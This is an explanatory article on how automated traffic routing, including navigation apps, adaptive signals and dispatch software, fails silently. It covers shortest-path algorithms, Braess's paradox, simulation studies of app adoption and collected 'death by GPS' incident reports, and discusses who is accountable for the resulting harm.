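# Silent failures in automated traffic routing, and who answers for the harm

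## How automated routing works and how it can fail without anyone noticing

Automated traffic routing is the use of software to decide which way vehicles go and who waits for whom. Its best-known form is the navigation app, such as Google Maps or Waze, which recommends a route to a driver. Cities also run traffic lights that retime themselves, ambulance services and taxi firms use software to match vehicles to calls, and transit agencies use it to draw up bus routes and timetables. People drove over a billion kilometres a day with Google Maps in 2020, according to *Google Maps 101*, an explainer by one of the company's product managers (Lau, 2020).

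Operators mostly judge automated routing systems by aggregate measures, which sum or average over many trips or people, such as mean delay or crashes per million miles. A system can score well on all of these measures and still send one car towards a river. This can happen without any software malfunction because of how a program picks a route.

### Finding the cheapest path

A routing program stores the road network as a graph, in which junctions are points and stretches of road are the links between them. Each link has a weight, usually the time it takes to drive, and the program searches for the route with the lowest total weight. The quantity that a routing or scheduling system minimises or maximises is called its objective. When the weights are driving times, the objective is total travel time.

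The textbook search method is Dijkstra's algorithm, from 1959. The program labels the starting point 0 and every other junction infinity. It then takes the unfinished junction with the smallest label and looks at each link leading out of it. If the junction's label plus the link's cost is lower than the label at the far end, the lower number replaces the old one. For a link from u to v with cost c(uv), the update is:

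d(v) ← min{ d(v), d(u) + c(uv) }

As long as no weight in the graph is negative, a junction's label is final once the program has taken that junction, so the search can stop when it takes the destination. Modern routers speed this up by computing parts of the answer in advance. *Route Planning in Transportation Networks* (Bast, Delling and colleagues, 2015), a standard survey, reports that driving directions can be computed at continental scale in milliseconds or less, and that all the leading methods find provably exact solutions. These solutions are exact for the weights in the graph, but the proofs don't establish that those weights match the road.

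Live traffic data affect routing through the costs assigned to roads. *ETA Prediction with Graph Neural Networks in Google Maps* (Derrow-Pinion, She and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that divides roads into segments of 50 to 100 metres on average. Its inputs include speeds from the last 34 minutes, in two-minute windows, and averages over the past 17 weeks for the same time of day and day of the week. It predicts travel times for now and for 10, 20, 30 and 60 minutes ahead, because a car reaches the far end of its route later than the near end. Developers who query Google's routing service can see the effect of live data by comparing two durations in the response, one calculated with current traffic and one without it (Google, *Specify how and if to include traffic data*).

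Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding the fastest route, can fail when travel times change over time. *Integrating ethical, societal and environmental issues into algorithm design courses* (Bellenguez, Brauner and colleagues, 2025) gives a toy network whose last link takes ten minutes for a driver who enters it at minute 1, but one minute for a driver who enters at minute 2. A driver who takes the quickest way to that link therefore arrives at minute 11, while one who takes a slower way arrives at minute 3. The algorithm keeps only the quickest way to each junction, so it misses the better route. It stays correct if a car that enters a link earlier also leaves it earlier, which the paper treats as a realistic condition for roads.

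### A bridge that the map marks as open

In this example, two roads connect a village to a town. The valley road takes 4 minutes to the river, 2 minutes over the bridge and 6 minutes into town, 12 in all. The ridge road takes 7 minutes to a crossroads and 8 minutes down the other side, 15 in all. Last night a flood washed out the bridge, but the map still marks it as open.

The program starts at the village and labels the near bank 4 minutes and the crossroads 7. From the near bank it labels the far bank 6, and from there the town 12. It then checks the route to the town through the crossroads, which takes 7 + 8 = 15 minutes, and keeps the 12. It returns the valley road, at 12 minutes, and reports success. That result is correct given the program's objective, which doesn't account for danger, and its data, which doesn't include the flood.

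If somebody records that the bridge is closed, the program can delete the link or give it an infinite travel time, and the result immediately changes to 15 minutes. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023), in which Google researchers learned route preferences from drivers' trips, similarly gives forbidden moves a reward of minus infinity. Lau says that local governments and drivers' reports help Google detect sudden changes such as mudslides and snowstorms. But somebody has to notice that the bridge is missing and report it before the next driver sets off.

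Traffic speeds alone would make the router switch to the ridge road only if they raised its estimated time for the bridge from 2 minutes to more than 5. A traffic jam can do that, but a missing bridge on a quiet road produces an absence of cars rather than a jam, and a router without fresh speeds has to use older ones. Waze's *Routing server* describes a fallback of this sort, in which the router applies an all-day average when it has no speeds for the hour in question, though this is a user-forum page and so weak evidence. Under such a rule, the router would keep estimating 2 minutes for the bridge.

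The designers could instead include danger in the objective. Suppose the program minimises travel time plus p × L, where p is the probability that a route ends in disaster and L is the number of minutes the designers treat as equivalent to that disaster. The bridge takes 12 minutes and the ridge road 15, so if the ridge road carries no such risk, the program chooses it whenever pL for the bridge exceeds 3. With L at 10,000 minutes, about a week, this happens when p is above 3 in 10,000. But if the data put p at zero for the bridge, the program chooses the bridge whatever the value of L. The designers therefore still need data about danger, and somebody has to choose L, because it can't be derived from traffic measurements.

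Such data are scarce. Xu, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Better Driver Safety*, argued that navigation systems usually lack road-safety information and therefore treat all roads as equally safe. This overstates the problem for Google Maps, which, according to Lau, was already less likely to recommend unpaved or muddy roads. The researchers proposed labeling each road segment as safe or high-risk based on its star rating from the International Road Assessment Programme, with three stars out of five as the threshold. Even in the best-covered regions, such as Europe, raters had scored only 5.4% of segments on average, so the researchers trained a classifier to predict the missing labels from public map and traffic data. Neither the ratings nor the predicted labels would have caught the washed-out bridge, because the ratings measure design features, such as width and surface, and a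 bridge's rating doesn't change when a flood damages it.

Drivers' behaviour can sometimes correct a map. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* describes a case from Nottingham that is the reverse of the bridge case. The map data marked a good road as private property because it had a gate, although the gate was never shut, and the alternative was a long, narrow detour. Drivers went through the gate anyway, and a model with an adjustable value for every link learned from their recorded trips to favour the gated road.

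The opposite error is harder to learn from. A driver who reaches the missing bridge, turns back to the village and takes the ridge road needs 4 + 4 + 15 = 23 minutes. Before training, the Google researchers removed trips that contained loops or were unusually long. They had good reason to, since such trips say little about which route people prefer, but the filter would probably have discarded this one. (Google has other channels for closures, as above.)

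Averages hide the delay on the same trip. The driver lost 8 minutes compared with the best route available, which comes to about a twentieth of a second per trip when averaged over 10,000 trips. *Low-Rank Cyclostationarity Predictive Routing Is Almost as Good as Real-Time Data-based Routing* (2026), which uses a year of travel times from about 5,000 road segments in Seoul, warns that a low average "regret", the extra time a predicted route takes compared with one chosen using live data, can coexist with occasional severe delays. If a driver fails to stop at the river, the trip may not enter the average at all. Derrow-Pinion and colleagues score a prediction by how far it is from the observed travel time, and a trip with no arrival has no travel time to compare.

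### Signals, dispatch and timetables

A navigation app only suggests a route, so a driver who sees that it leads into a river can ignore it. Other systems give people less opportunity to override the route, and a driverless fleet gives them none, because the vehicle itself carries out the route.

Adaptive signal control uses software to adjust traffic light timings automatically to measured traffic, whereas conventional lights follow a daily schedule that engineers set in advance. *Adaptive Signal Control Technology*, a US Federal Highway Administration page last modified in 2017, says that sensors collect data, software works out better timings, and the system puts them into effect, every few minutes. The system applies these timings directly, and drivers must obey the lights. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Adaptive Signals* lists the aims as throughput, average travel time, delay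 and fuel. These aims don't settle who should go first when road users compete for time. *AI-powered traffic lights are coming to an intersection near you* (Mirjalili, 2026) gives the example of a school crossing at 8:30 in the morning, where cars, a full bus, a cyclist and children on foot all need the same seconds of green. A bad choice looks like an ordinary wait. The Federal Highway Administration counts fewer complaints among the benefits of adaptive control, but complaints have also alerted agencies to poor timings. It says that without complaints, agencies may leave poor conventional timings in place for months or years.

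A dispatch system is software that assigns vehicles to calls, passengers or deliveries. It typically starts from a table of travel times between every free vehicle and every waiting call. For 40 ambulances and 10 calls, that is 400 entries, which the methods in Bast and colleagues can fill with about as much computation as 50 single searches. A rule then matches vehicles to calls, for example by sending the nearest vehicle or by keeping one in reserve for the far side of town. The travel times may be wrong, since ambulances do not move like cars. One shortcut, which *Beyond Heuristics and Commercial Navigation* (2026) tests against observed ambulance trips, multiplies the Google Maps estimate by 0.95. Multiplying every estimate by the same number leaves the ranking of the ambulances unchanged, so if the car-based times put the wrong one first, the adjusted times do too. Some dispatch systems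 propose a vehicle to a human dispatcher, and others send the order straight to the crew's screen.

Timetable and bus-route optimisers plan services weeks or months before anyone travels, whereas journey planners find a passenger's way through an existing timetable. Optimisers take the stops, expected passengers, buses and drivers' hours and produce a plan of which bus runs where and when. They often minimise cost or the number of buses, within limits such as a longest permitted ride. Formally the optimiser only advises, because an agency has to adopt the plan. But an official who approves several hundred runs at once may never look at the one that leaves a child at an unlit stop, and passengers cannot decline the plan.

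Where software acts directly, protection depends on a manual override that lets a named person stop or replace an automated decision in time to prevent harm. That person has only minutes to redirect an ambulance but may have until the start of term to correct a bus timetable.

### Terms for what goes wrong

A silent failure is a wrong or harmful output that the system delivers as normal, with no alarm, error message or report. The 12-minute route is a silent failure from the moment it appears on the screen, even if nobody drives it. If the app had frozen or displayed "no route found", it would also have failed, but the driver would have known.

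A near miss is an event that could have injured someone but didn't, because of chance or someone's reaction. For example, a driver sees a gap in the road in the headlights and stops a metre short. Researchers can look for near misses using surrogate safety measures. These are frequent, measurable events, such as hard braking, that researchers use to estimate the risk of rarer crashes.

An untraced harm is an injury or death that an automated decision contributed to, but that nobody has connected to that decision. For example, a car goes into a river, the police record a loss of control in bad weather, and nobody examines the driver's phone. Or an ambulance takes 8 minutes longer because it was routed along a valley road, and the hospital records a cardiac arrest.

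Silent failures, near misses and untraced harms are different things, so a count of one is not an estimate of another. Many silent failures hurt nobody. A near miss can follow a clear warning that the driver chose to ignore. If a coroner examines the phone and finds the route, the death is no longer an untraced harm, even though the failure was silent when it happened.

Accountability, moral responsibility and liability are different ways of answering for harm. Accountability is an obligation to explain and justify a decision to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. Moral responsibility concerns whether a person deserves blame, and the usual conditions are knowledge and control. Philosophers use the term "responsibility gap" for cases where nobody seems to meet those conditions. Liability is a legal duty to compensate for damage. A road official may have to explain a late closure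 notice to the council without owing anyone money, and a company may owe compensation even if nobody in it deserves blame. A duty-holder is the person or body named in a rule as answerable for a system's safety.

### The parties behind one decision

At least six parties had a hand in the 12-minute route, or would have in a city or fleet that used the same software.

| Party | What it controls | In the bridge example |
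|---|---|---|
| Road authority | Inspection, barriers, closure notices | Learns of the flood and publishes the closure |
| Map supplier | The graph and the status of each link | Changes the bridge from open to closed |
| App or software provider | The search, the live data, the display | Delivers the route, with or without a warning |
| Those who set the objective | What counts as a cost, and how much | Decide whether danger counts at all |
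| Operating city or fleet | Whether to use the system, and who may override it | Tells its crews to follow the route or lets them depart from it |
| Driver | The vehicle | Follows the route, or turns back |

One organisation can fill several of these roles. A large app company may maintain the map, run the search and set the objective, while a small taxi firm may buy the whole package and never learn what it minimises. Even inside a large company, the objective can be hard to see. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* compares its model with an existing formula that added hand-tuned penalties, for things such as U-turns and unpaved roads, to travel time. The researchers were given that formula but could not see all of its underlying features.

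## Theory and simulation: how harm can arise from many individually reasonable routes

The router in the bridge example sent a car towards a river because its map was out of date. Routing can also go wrong when the map is correct and every driver gets the fastest route. Travel time on a road depends on how many people use it, so a route that is fastest for one driver can slow down everyone else on the same road. Mathematicians and economists worked out the theory decades before navigation apps existed, and researchers now test it in simulated cities using routes from the apps.

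### Braess's paradox

In 1968 the German mathematician Dietrich Braess showed that a new road can make every trip slower. *Braess's Paradox* (Rathour, 2021), a set of slides, reproduces the usual textbook version, in which 4,000 drivers make the same trip through either town A or town B. Each route has a narrow link, which takes T/100 minutes when T drivers use it, and a wide link, which always takes 45 minutes. The narrow link comes first on the route through A and last on the route through B.

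If 2,000 drivers take each route, every trip takes 2,000/100 + 45 = 65 minutes. Nobody gains by switching, because the narrow link on the other route would then carry 2,001 cars and take slightly longer.

Now the city opens a shortcut from A to B that takes no time to drive. The first driver to try it uses both narrow links and arrives after about 40 minutes. Once all 2,000 drivers on the A route have switched, their trip takes 20 + 40 = 60 minutes, which is still better than 65. But the last link now carries all 4,000 cars, so the drivers who go through B need 45 + 40 = 85 minutes, although they have changed nothing. They switch to the shortcut too, and everyone's trip then takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. No driver can save time by going back, because either old route now takes 85 minutes.

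The shortcut adds 15 minutes to each of these drivers' trips, or 1,000 hours in total each time they all travel. An app that recommends it is still right each time, because that route takes 80 minutes and the next-best takes 85. If the app's owner measures success by time saved over the next-best route, the owner will record a gain of 5 minutes per trip. The loss appears only if somebody compares the travel times with those from before the shortcut opened.

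Some evidence of this comes from real roads. *How Bad Is Selfish Routing?* (Roughgarden and Tardos, 2002) cites reports from around 1970 that new roads in congested cities had made traffic worse. In Stuttgart, for example, traffic reportedly improved only after the city closed part of a newly built road.

### Equilibrium, optimum and the price of anarchy

The 80-minute outcome is a user equilibrium, meaning no driver can shorten their own trip by changing route. All the routes in use between two places then take the same time, and no unused route is faster. A system optimum is an assignment of drivers to routes that minimises total travel time.

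With the shortcut open, the lowest possible average travel time is slightly under 65 minutes, according to *Braess's Paradox as a Routing Problem*, a page from HEGL, a mathematics lab in Heidelberg. This requires 500 drivers to take the shortcut and 1,750 to take each of the old routes. Each narrow link then carries 2,250 cars and takes 22.5 minutes, so the 500 arrive after 45 minutes and the other 3,500 after 67.5, an average of about 64.7 minutes.

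This optimum gives the lowest possible average travel time, but it is hard to maintain. Any of the 3,500 drivers could save more than 22 minutes by taking the shortcut, so somebody would have to stop them. These drivers, who are the majority, would also have reason to complain, because their trips take 2.5 minutes longer than they did before the shortcut opened.

Equilibrium and optimum differ because drivers don't bear all the travel time their choices add. A driver who joins a narrow link with T cars on it spends T/100 minutes there and adds a hundredth of a minute, or 0.6 seconds, to the trip of each of the other T drivers. Those delays add up to another T/100 minutes, so half the travel time the driver adds falls on other people, in amounts that none of them could notice.

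The price of anarchy is the worst-case ratio of total travel time at equilibrium to total travel time at the optimum. In the example the ratio is 80/64.7, or about 1.24. Roughgarden and Tardos proved that it never exceeds 4/3 in a network of any size or shape, provided that each link's travel time is a linear function of its traffic:

total time at equilibrium ≤ 4/3 × total time at optimum

The proof also assumes that each car is a negligible part of the traffic, that drivers know the travel times exactly, that the time on a link depends only on the traffic on that link, and that the same trips take place in both cases. The model describes a steady state, such as a commute that drivers have long settled into, so it doesn't cover the morning after a flood.

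Linearity matters most, because real roads flow freely up to a point and then clog. Suppose one road always takes 60 minutes and another takes 60 × xᵖ minutes, where x is the share of drivers who use it. At equilibrium everyone takes the second road, which is never slower than the first, and every trip takes 60 minutes. With p = 1, the best split is half and half, which gives an average of 45 minutes, so the ratio of the equilibrium average to the best average is exactly 4/3. With p = 10, the second road stays fast until it is nearly full. The best split puts 79% of drivers on it, which gives an average of about 17 minutes and a ratio of 3.5. The ratio grows without limit as p increases. For such cases, Roughgarden and Tardos proved instead that selfish routing takes no more total time than the best possible routing of twice as many drivers.

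The 4/3 bound covers only the total travel time across all drivers. The 500 people whose trip would take 45 minutes at the optimum take 80 minutes at equilibrium, about 1.8 times as long.

### When some drivers follow an app

Drivers don't have to be selfish for this to happen. Roughgarden and Tardos note that the same equilibrium arises when a network computes the fastest route for each driver. That is roughly what a navigation app does for its users, while other drivers take their usual routes.

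In *Potential detrimental effects of real-time route recommendations in traffic networks*, Toso, Frasca and Kibangou (2023) modelled this mixture on two routes that share an access road. A fraction α of drivers (the penetration rate) uses an app that reports current travel times, and the rest split between the routes in fixed proportions. A compliance parameter sets how strongly app users favour the faster route. Unlike most earlier models, this one limits how many cars can enter each route per hour. The researchers also assume that the two routes together have enough capacity for all the drivers.

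In a hypothetical example, 3,000 cars an hour choose between two routes that can each take 2,000, and drivers without the app split evenly. The short route is faster even when full, so every app user heads for it. If a fifth of drivers use the app, 600 of them and 1,200 others choose the short route, and all 1,800 fit. If half use it, 1,500 + 750 = 2,250 cars an hour head for the short route. The queue on its access road then grows by 250 cars an hour, while the long route has room for 1,250 more cars an hour. A queue forms once more than a third of drivers use the app.

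Toso and colleagues call this partial demand transfer. They proved that traffic in their model always settles into a single equilibrium. They also proved that when compliance is high, a high penetration rate is likely to lengthen the average trip and can leave a growing queue at the entrance. Simulations in Aimsun, a program that models individual vehicles, supported the mathematics. The app in the model compares times on the two routes but ignores the queue in front of them, which a real app would probably detect. But the model also lets drivers bound for the long route pass that queue freely, while on a real access road they and any ambulance behind them could be stuck in it.

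In earlier models, which Toso and colleagues review, apps can relieve main roads by moving traffic onto residential streets, a shift that several towns have tried to prevent. *Traffic flow splitting from crowdsourced digital route choice support* (2020) found that app users and other drivers can also split onto different routes, which may increase congestion.

### Simulations of real cities

Google ran the first large simulation with an app's own routes. In *Quantifying the sustainability impact of Google Maps*, Arora, Li and colleagues (2021) simulated traffic in Salt Lake City and estimated that Google Maps users saved an average of 6.5% of their travel time and 1.7% of their CO2 emissions. The estimated savings were 12.5% and 3.4% for users whom the app sent a different way from their original route. The traffic data came from the Covid-19 pandemic, when roads were emptier than usual,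 and the researchers expected larger savings once congestion returned.

Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024), in *The Traffic Concentration Effects of Urban Navigation Services*, found that this depends on how many people use the app. They simulated the morning peak in Florence, Milan and Rome with SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator. They took the trips from GPS records of private cars and the recommended routes from Google Maps, Bing Maps, Mapbox and three versions of TomTom. For each service, they raised adoption from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points and ran each step ten times, each time choosing at random which vehicles would follow the recommendations. The other vehicles took the fastest route the simulator could find using travel times distorted to imitate drivers' imperfect knowledge of a city.

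The study tracked CO2 per vehicle and route diversity (the number of road segments that at least one vehicle used). The table shows changes from zero to full adoption unless otherwise noted, and the ranges cover the different services.

| City | Route diversity, heavy traffic | CO2, light traffic | CO2, heavy traffic | Major roads' share of CO2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florence | down 11.8–14.3% | down 2.2–5.0% | largest saving at 70–80% adoption, smaller beyond | from 17.6% to 36.3% |
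| Milan | down 3.8–6.9% | down 6.6–11.1% | down 19–22% with Google Maps and TomTom; Mapbox and Bing Maps did best at 60–70% adoption | from 9.9% to 26.4% |
| Rome | down 9.7–14.3% | between 3.7% down and 2.4% up | at high adoption, up 9.1% with Bing Maps, 4.6% with Mapbox, 2.2% with Google Maps and 0.5% with TomTom Fastest | from 26.0% to 33.7% |

In Rome, Google Maps reduced emissions most when 40% of drivers followed it, and at high adoption the city emitted more than if nobody had followed it. TomTom's eco-routing, which takes fuel into account, showed the same general pattern as the other services, so a route that saves fuel for one car may not save any when thousands take it.

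To find the cause, Cornacchia and colleagues repeated the experiment on an artificial grid of identical streets. When all the cars had the same origin and destination, rising adoption concentrated them on fewer streets, but emissions kept falling. When a second stream of traffic crossed the first, the savings levelled off because the fastest routes met in the middle of the grid.

The findings on concentration seem to contradict the earlier models, in which apps pushed traffic onto small streets, probably because the models make different assumptions about people without an app. If these people stick to the main roads they know, an app spreads traffic out. Cornacchia and colleagues instead multiplied each road's travel time by a random factor between 1 and 5, which scatters drivers over back streets, so following an app concentrates them again. Part of the fall in route diversity is therefore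 built into the set-up. The results were consistent with upper limits of 3 and 7, but changing the limit does not test what happens when drivers prefer main roads.

Concentration could also affect health. In Rome, moving from 50% to full adoption shifted a further 3.9% of all emissions onto the most polluted fifth of road segments. Other pollutants and noise rose and fell almost exactly with CO2, so people living beside those roads would be exposed to more of both. If someone there fell ill as a result, it would be an extreme case of untraced harm, because no single route caused it.

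### From simulation to a trial on the road

More recent research has examined what could spread the traffic out. *A computational framework for quantifying route diversification in road networks* (2025) introduces DiverCity, a measure for studying how a city's layout, especially its highways and ring roads, limits the variety of routes drivers can take.

Cornacchia and colleagues argued that experiments on real roads face serious obstacles, partly because traffic conditions never repeat exactly and an app company has data only on its own users. Google has since run one, a six-month trial in ten large US cities, which Arora and Kreidieh (2026) describe in *The power of collaboration*. In each city the researchers picked about 100 congested road segments. On some days Google Maps penalized these segments when ranking routes, so other routes with similar travel times ranked higher. On other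 days it worked as usual. The change altered the recommendations for fewer than 2% of observed trips.

The median speed gain was about 2% on the targeted segments and 0.35% across all segments that gained or lost traffic, rising to 0.5% at peak times. Fuel consumption rates on the targeted segments fell by 0.5% to 1.0%. These effects are small and come from the company that makes the app, but they were measured in real traffic and support the theory's central claim that routing each driver separately wastes some of a network's capacity.

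In Atlanta, the trial moved cars off the central highway and onto roads around the edge of the city. Arora and Kreidieh report that average speeds on these roads held up despite the extra traffic, but give no figures for crashes, or for people walking and cycling there. More cars at the same speed could mean more danger for a child crossing the road, and average speeds wouldn't show it.

### Ambulances at traffic lights

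Suppose an ambulance approaches an adaptive signal that will stay red for another 40 seconds, while 20 cars are about to cross on green. If the controller switches the light at once, the ambulance saves 40 seconds and the cars lose 800 seconds between them. A controller that minimises total delay will keep the ambulance waiting. To change that, the designers have to give each second of the ambulance's time more than 20 times the weight of a second of a car's. Choosing that weight is a value judgement, like choosing the weight given to disaster in the bridge example.

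Many cities avoid the calculation with signal pre-emption, a rule that gives an approaching emergency vehicle a green light regardless of the delay to others. But if the controller fails to detect an ambulance, the ambulance meets an ordinary red light and nothing indicates the error.

Researchers have simulated controllers that learn by trial and error to jointly choose an ambulance's route and set the traffic lights along it. The two decisions affect each other. The fastest route depends on which lights will change, and a green light can release a queue of cars into the street the ambulance needs next. Such simulations have to report the ambulance's travel time separately, because the average over all vehicles would hide it.

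Estimating deaths from a simulated ambulance delay requires a further assumption. A common rule of thumb is that the chance of surviving a cardiac arrest falls by 7–10% with each minute without treatment. This gives an estimate only for cardiac arrests, and only if nobody starts treatment before the ambulance arrives.

### What the models leave out

Researchers can rerun the same morning without the app in a simulation, but not on a real road. Simulation is therefore useful for finding losses that are small for each person but large in total, such as the 15 minutes in Braess's example. It is much less useful for finding rare and severe harm.

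Most of these studies measure delay and emissions. Traffic simulators normally use driver models that keep a safe distance, so a standard run produces few crashes. Some researchers include danger in the routing objective. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems on users, items* (2024) describes a simulation of "safety routing", which avoids areas with more accidents or crime. It made routes more complicated and moved traffic away from the areas marked as unsafe. These effects on traffic don't establish that fewer people would get hurt. Cornacchia and colleagues list crash risk among the topics their framework could study in future.

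The washed-out bridge could not occur in their simulation, because the simulated cars drive on the map itself and any road that is open on the map is open to them. The researchers also corrected map errors that would have caused unrealistic jams, and they requested routes for future dates so that accidents and roadworks would not affect the recommendations. Both choices make sense in a study of ordinary traffic, but they remove the conditions in which a router is most likely to send someone into danger.

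The models also simplify how drivers behave. Equilibrium models cannot show how a driver's route changes as congestion builds up, according to *Simulating the Impact of Dynamic Rerouting on Metropolitan-Scale Traffic Systems* (2022). In the three Italian cities, every simulated vehicle in the app group took the recommended route, whereas real drivers sometimes turn back when a road looks wrong and sometimes keep going when they shouldn't.

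## Collected incident reports: what is known about drivers sent into danger

Researchers have used news reports to study what happens to real drivers when an app sends them into danger, because simulations can't show this. Lin, Kuehl and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding "Death by GPS"*, collected 158 news stories about crashes, strandings and other serious mishaps in which a navigation device or app played a part. They described this as the first systematic study of the subject. The stories appeared from 2010 onwards, so they cover the dashboard devices and phone apps of that period rather than today's.

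### How the 2017 study found its cases

The researchers used news stories because they could find no official record. They contacted police departments, including those in Minneapolis and Aachen, and two US federal agencies, the National Transportation Safety Board and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. None had a database of such incidents. Public-health researchers had already faced this problem with other rare events. One team used 107 news articles to study collisions between wheelchairs and motor vehicles, which police reports don't list separately.

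Lin and colleagues searched LexisNexis, a news database, for stories in English. They refined their keywords until 40.8% of the results were relevant, which gave them 408 articles. Two researchers read them all and removed the many opinion columns about "death by GPS" in general. They also kept only the more detailed of any two articles about the same incident, leaving 158 articles.

Two members of the team with degrees in both geography and computer science then sorted the stories by type of incident, seriousness, technical cause and other features. They developed the categories on 10 articles and tested them by separately coding the same 40 articles. Their Cohen's kappa for technical cause was 0.79, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They left a category blank when a story gave too little information to code it.

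### What happened to the drivers

| Type of incident | Number | Share of 158 |
|---|---|---|
| Crash involving one vehicle | 51 | 32% |
| Crash with another vehicle | 26 | 17% |
| Crash with a pedestrian or cyclist | 13 | 8% |
| Stranded or stuck | 31 | 20% |
| Long detour | 25 | 16% |
| Driving on the wrong side of the road | 7 | 4% |
| Trespass | 5 | 3% |

Fifty-two people, two of them children, died in 44 incidents (the paper's text once gives 45). Another 23 incidents caused serious injuries, and the remaining 91 led to property damage, legal trouble or inconvenience. One group of skiers set out for La Plagne, a resort in the Alps, and arrived in Plagne, a town 715 km away.

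The count of 52 deaths includes cases where the route may have been perfectly good. Distraction played a part in 21 of the fatal incidents, and in five of those the driver was using a feature that wasn't needed for navigation at that moment. One driver killed a cyclist while zooming in on the map.

Single-vehicle collisions made up 57% of the crashes in the collection, compared with 15% in a representative US sample of crashes reported by police. Collisions with buildings, walls, guardrails and low bridges made up 42%, compared with less than 2% in the US sample. Part of this difference is probably real, because a router that doesn't account for vehicle height can send lorries under bridges that are too low for them. But local newspapers are also more likely to cover such crashes, so the collection may overrepresent them.

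Strandings were more common than expected on dirt roads and in severe weather. A British couple and their children spent four days stuck on an unsealed road in Australia after torrential rain turned it to mud. They had followed their satnav because they thought its route was a significant shortcut.

### What was wrong with the routes

The researchers' table of technical causes covers 120 of the 158 incidents. In 64 of them, or 53%, the map contained the road but information about it was missing or wrong. Thirty of these errors concerned the road's physical characteristics, such as width or surface, and 17 concerned the clearance under a bridge or other obstacle. Missing or wrongly drawn roads accounted for only five incidents.

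According to the paper's summary, missing data on road characteristics contributed to "over 24%" of incidents. This appears to refer to those 30 cases, which are 25% of the 120 incidents with a known cause. Among all 158 incidents, the true share is between 19%, if none of the 38 unclassified incidents had this cause, and 43%, if all of them did.

Lin and colleagues concluded that map suppliers were adding roads faster than they were adding the facts needed to use them safely. They suggested leaving a road out of the network until the supplier knows at least its surface and clearance height. That would keep some cars off bad tracks, but it could also hide the only road to a remote farm.

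In 18 incidents the problem was the route preference. A Canadian couple chose the "shortest path" option in rural Nevada, which took them onto a rarely maintained road. They were stranded for 49 days, and the husband died. In the Arizona Department of Transportation's *Don't let GPS navigation apps replace common sense when you pick route*, a sheriff's search-and-rescue coordinator explains that a router set to minimise distance connects any roads in its inventory without data on their condition, whereas one set to minimise time will generally stay on paved or well-maintained roads.

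Another 18 incidents involved the instructions or the display. In one, a driver came at night to a place where a motorway ramp ran directly beside a railway. His device told him to turn right, and he turned onto the tracks. Ten kilometres later he jumped out before a train destroyed the car.

The display can also hide a mistake the driver has already made. GPS positions are slightly inaccurate, so navigation software "snaps" the car to the nearest road on the map. In three other cases of driving on railway tracks, the researchers thought this snapping had probably made the drivers believe they were still on the road. They proposed that devices detect a small, persistent mismatch between the GPS position and the mapped road, and prompt the driver to look outside.

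### What the news leaves out

News stories over-represent some incidents, particularly fatal ones. The researchers also searched only in English, so about 97% of the stories they collected came from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, New Zealand or Australia.

The collection has no count of trips either, so it can't give the risk of a journey. For example, 78% of the drivers whom the researchers could classify were away from their home area. This sounds as if strangers run a much higher risk than locals, but people also use navigation more when they don't know the way. If s is the share of navigated trips made by non-locals, their risk relative to that of locals is:

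relative risk = (78/22) × (1 − s)/s

If non-locals make half of all navigated trips, their risk is about 3.5 times that of locals. If they make 78%, the risk is the same for both groups, and if they make 90%, it is lower for non-locals. Nobody knows the actual share for these incidents, and 37% of the stories didn't contain enough information to say whether the driver was local.

Other deaths are missing because nobody knew that an app was involved. Each of the 44 fatal incidents had a witness or some other evidence of the device's role. Lin and colleagues thought it likely that navigation technology had also contributed to a significant number of deadly accidents that left no such evidence. These could offset the over-reporting of known deaths. Only three of the 120 classified incidents involved a temporary blockage, the category closest to the washed-out bridge. Such errors may be rare,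 or they may seldom leave anyone able to describe the route.

A news story that mentions the app may still be a poor guide to the cause. In *How linguistic patterns obscure responsibility in newspaper coverage of traffic crashes*, von Schneidemesser, Bettge and colleagues analysed 229 articles from German-speaking countries and argued that their wording obscures who was responsible. Two coders who agree on the content of such an article can still both be wrong about the crash.

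Near misses rarely become news. WSOC-TV's *'Man could have died'* describes an exception in Wingate, North Carolina, where a farmer said that GPS had led an ambulance up a private dead-end road and that neighbours had to guide it to the patient. He had videos of emergency vehicles turning round there, and he said residents had repeatedly tried to get the map corrected. If the neighbours had not helped, the incident would probably have looked like an ordinary ambulance delay.

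There was still no database when *Traffic jam by GPS* (Schade, Savino and colleagues, 2024) applied the same method to the harm that navigation does to neighbourhoods. The researchers screened 3,052 articles and found 90 separate incidents from 2010 to 2023, mostly in the United Kingdom and the United States. Congestion appeared in 34 of the stories and accidents in nine. They had to leave out many other stories about traffic on unsuitable roads because the reporter hadn't mentioned navigation. So this collection, too, contains only cases that somebody had already linked to navigation.

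The articles give some idea of who can fix a bad route. Governments succeeded with 19 of the 26 measures they tried, and residents with one of six. Governments got streets removed from an app, but residents who tried the same thing failed.

### Cases since 2017

Orr (2023), in *Google Maps Still Sending Drivers To Unmaintained Dirt Roads During Blizzards*, reported that navigation apps had been wrongly directing people off Interstate 80 in Wyoming for seven months. In summer the error mostly delayed them, but in December 2022 nine motorists got stuck in a blizzard on unmaintained roads. The apps included those roads in their maps but evidently didn't account for the lack of winter maintenance, and months of publicity had not led to a correction.

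In November 2023, Google Maps sent drivers returning from Las Vegas onto a dirt track in the Mojave Desert. A columnist caught in the traffic, writing in Pacific Coast Business Times (2025), cites news reports that thousands of vehicles took the detours and that some early arrivals crawled along at two or three miles an hour. Google apologised. After a driver got stuck on a rocky mountain track in Utah in July 2024, a Google spokesperson told Fox News that the company aims to use paved roads "whenever possible" (*Google Maps gets massive AI upgrade with 5 new features*). In June 2026, two German tourists burst two tyres on a back-country road in Wyoming, according to Cowboy State Daily's *German Tourists Get Stuck In Bighorns After Following Google Maps* (2026).

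**Wildfires in California.** During the fires around Los Angeles in December 2017, police reportedly asked drivers to avoid navigation apps, which were steering people towards burning neighbourhoods because the streets there were empty. The apps correctly showed that the roads were clear of traffic, but they had no data on where the fire was. Emergency services knew that best, and the app companies could have stopped routing drivers onto those roads once they were told. The press accounts don't establish how many drivers came near the flames.

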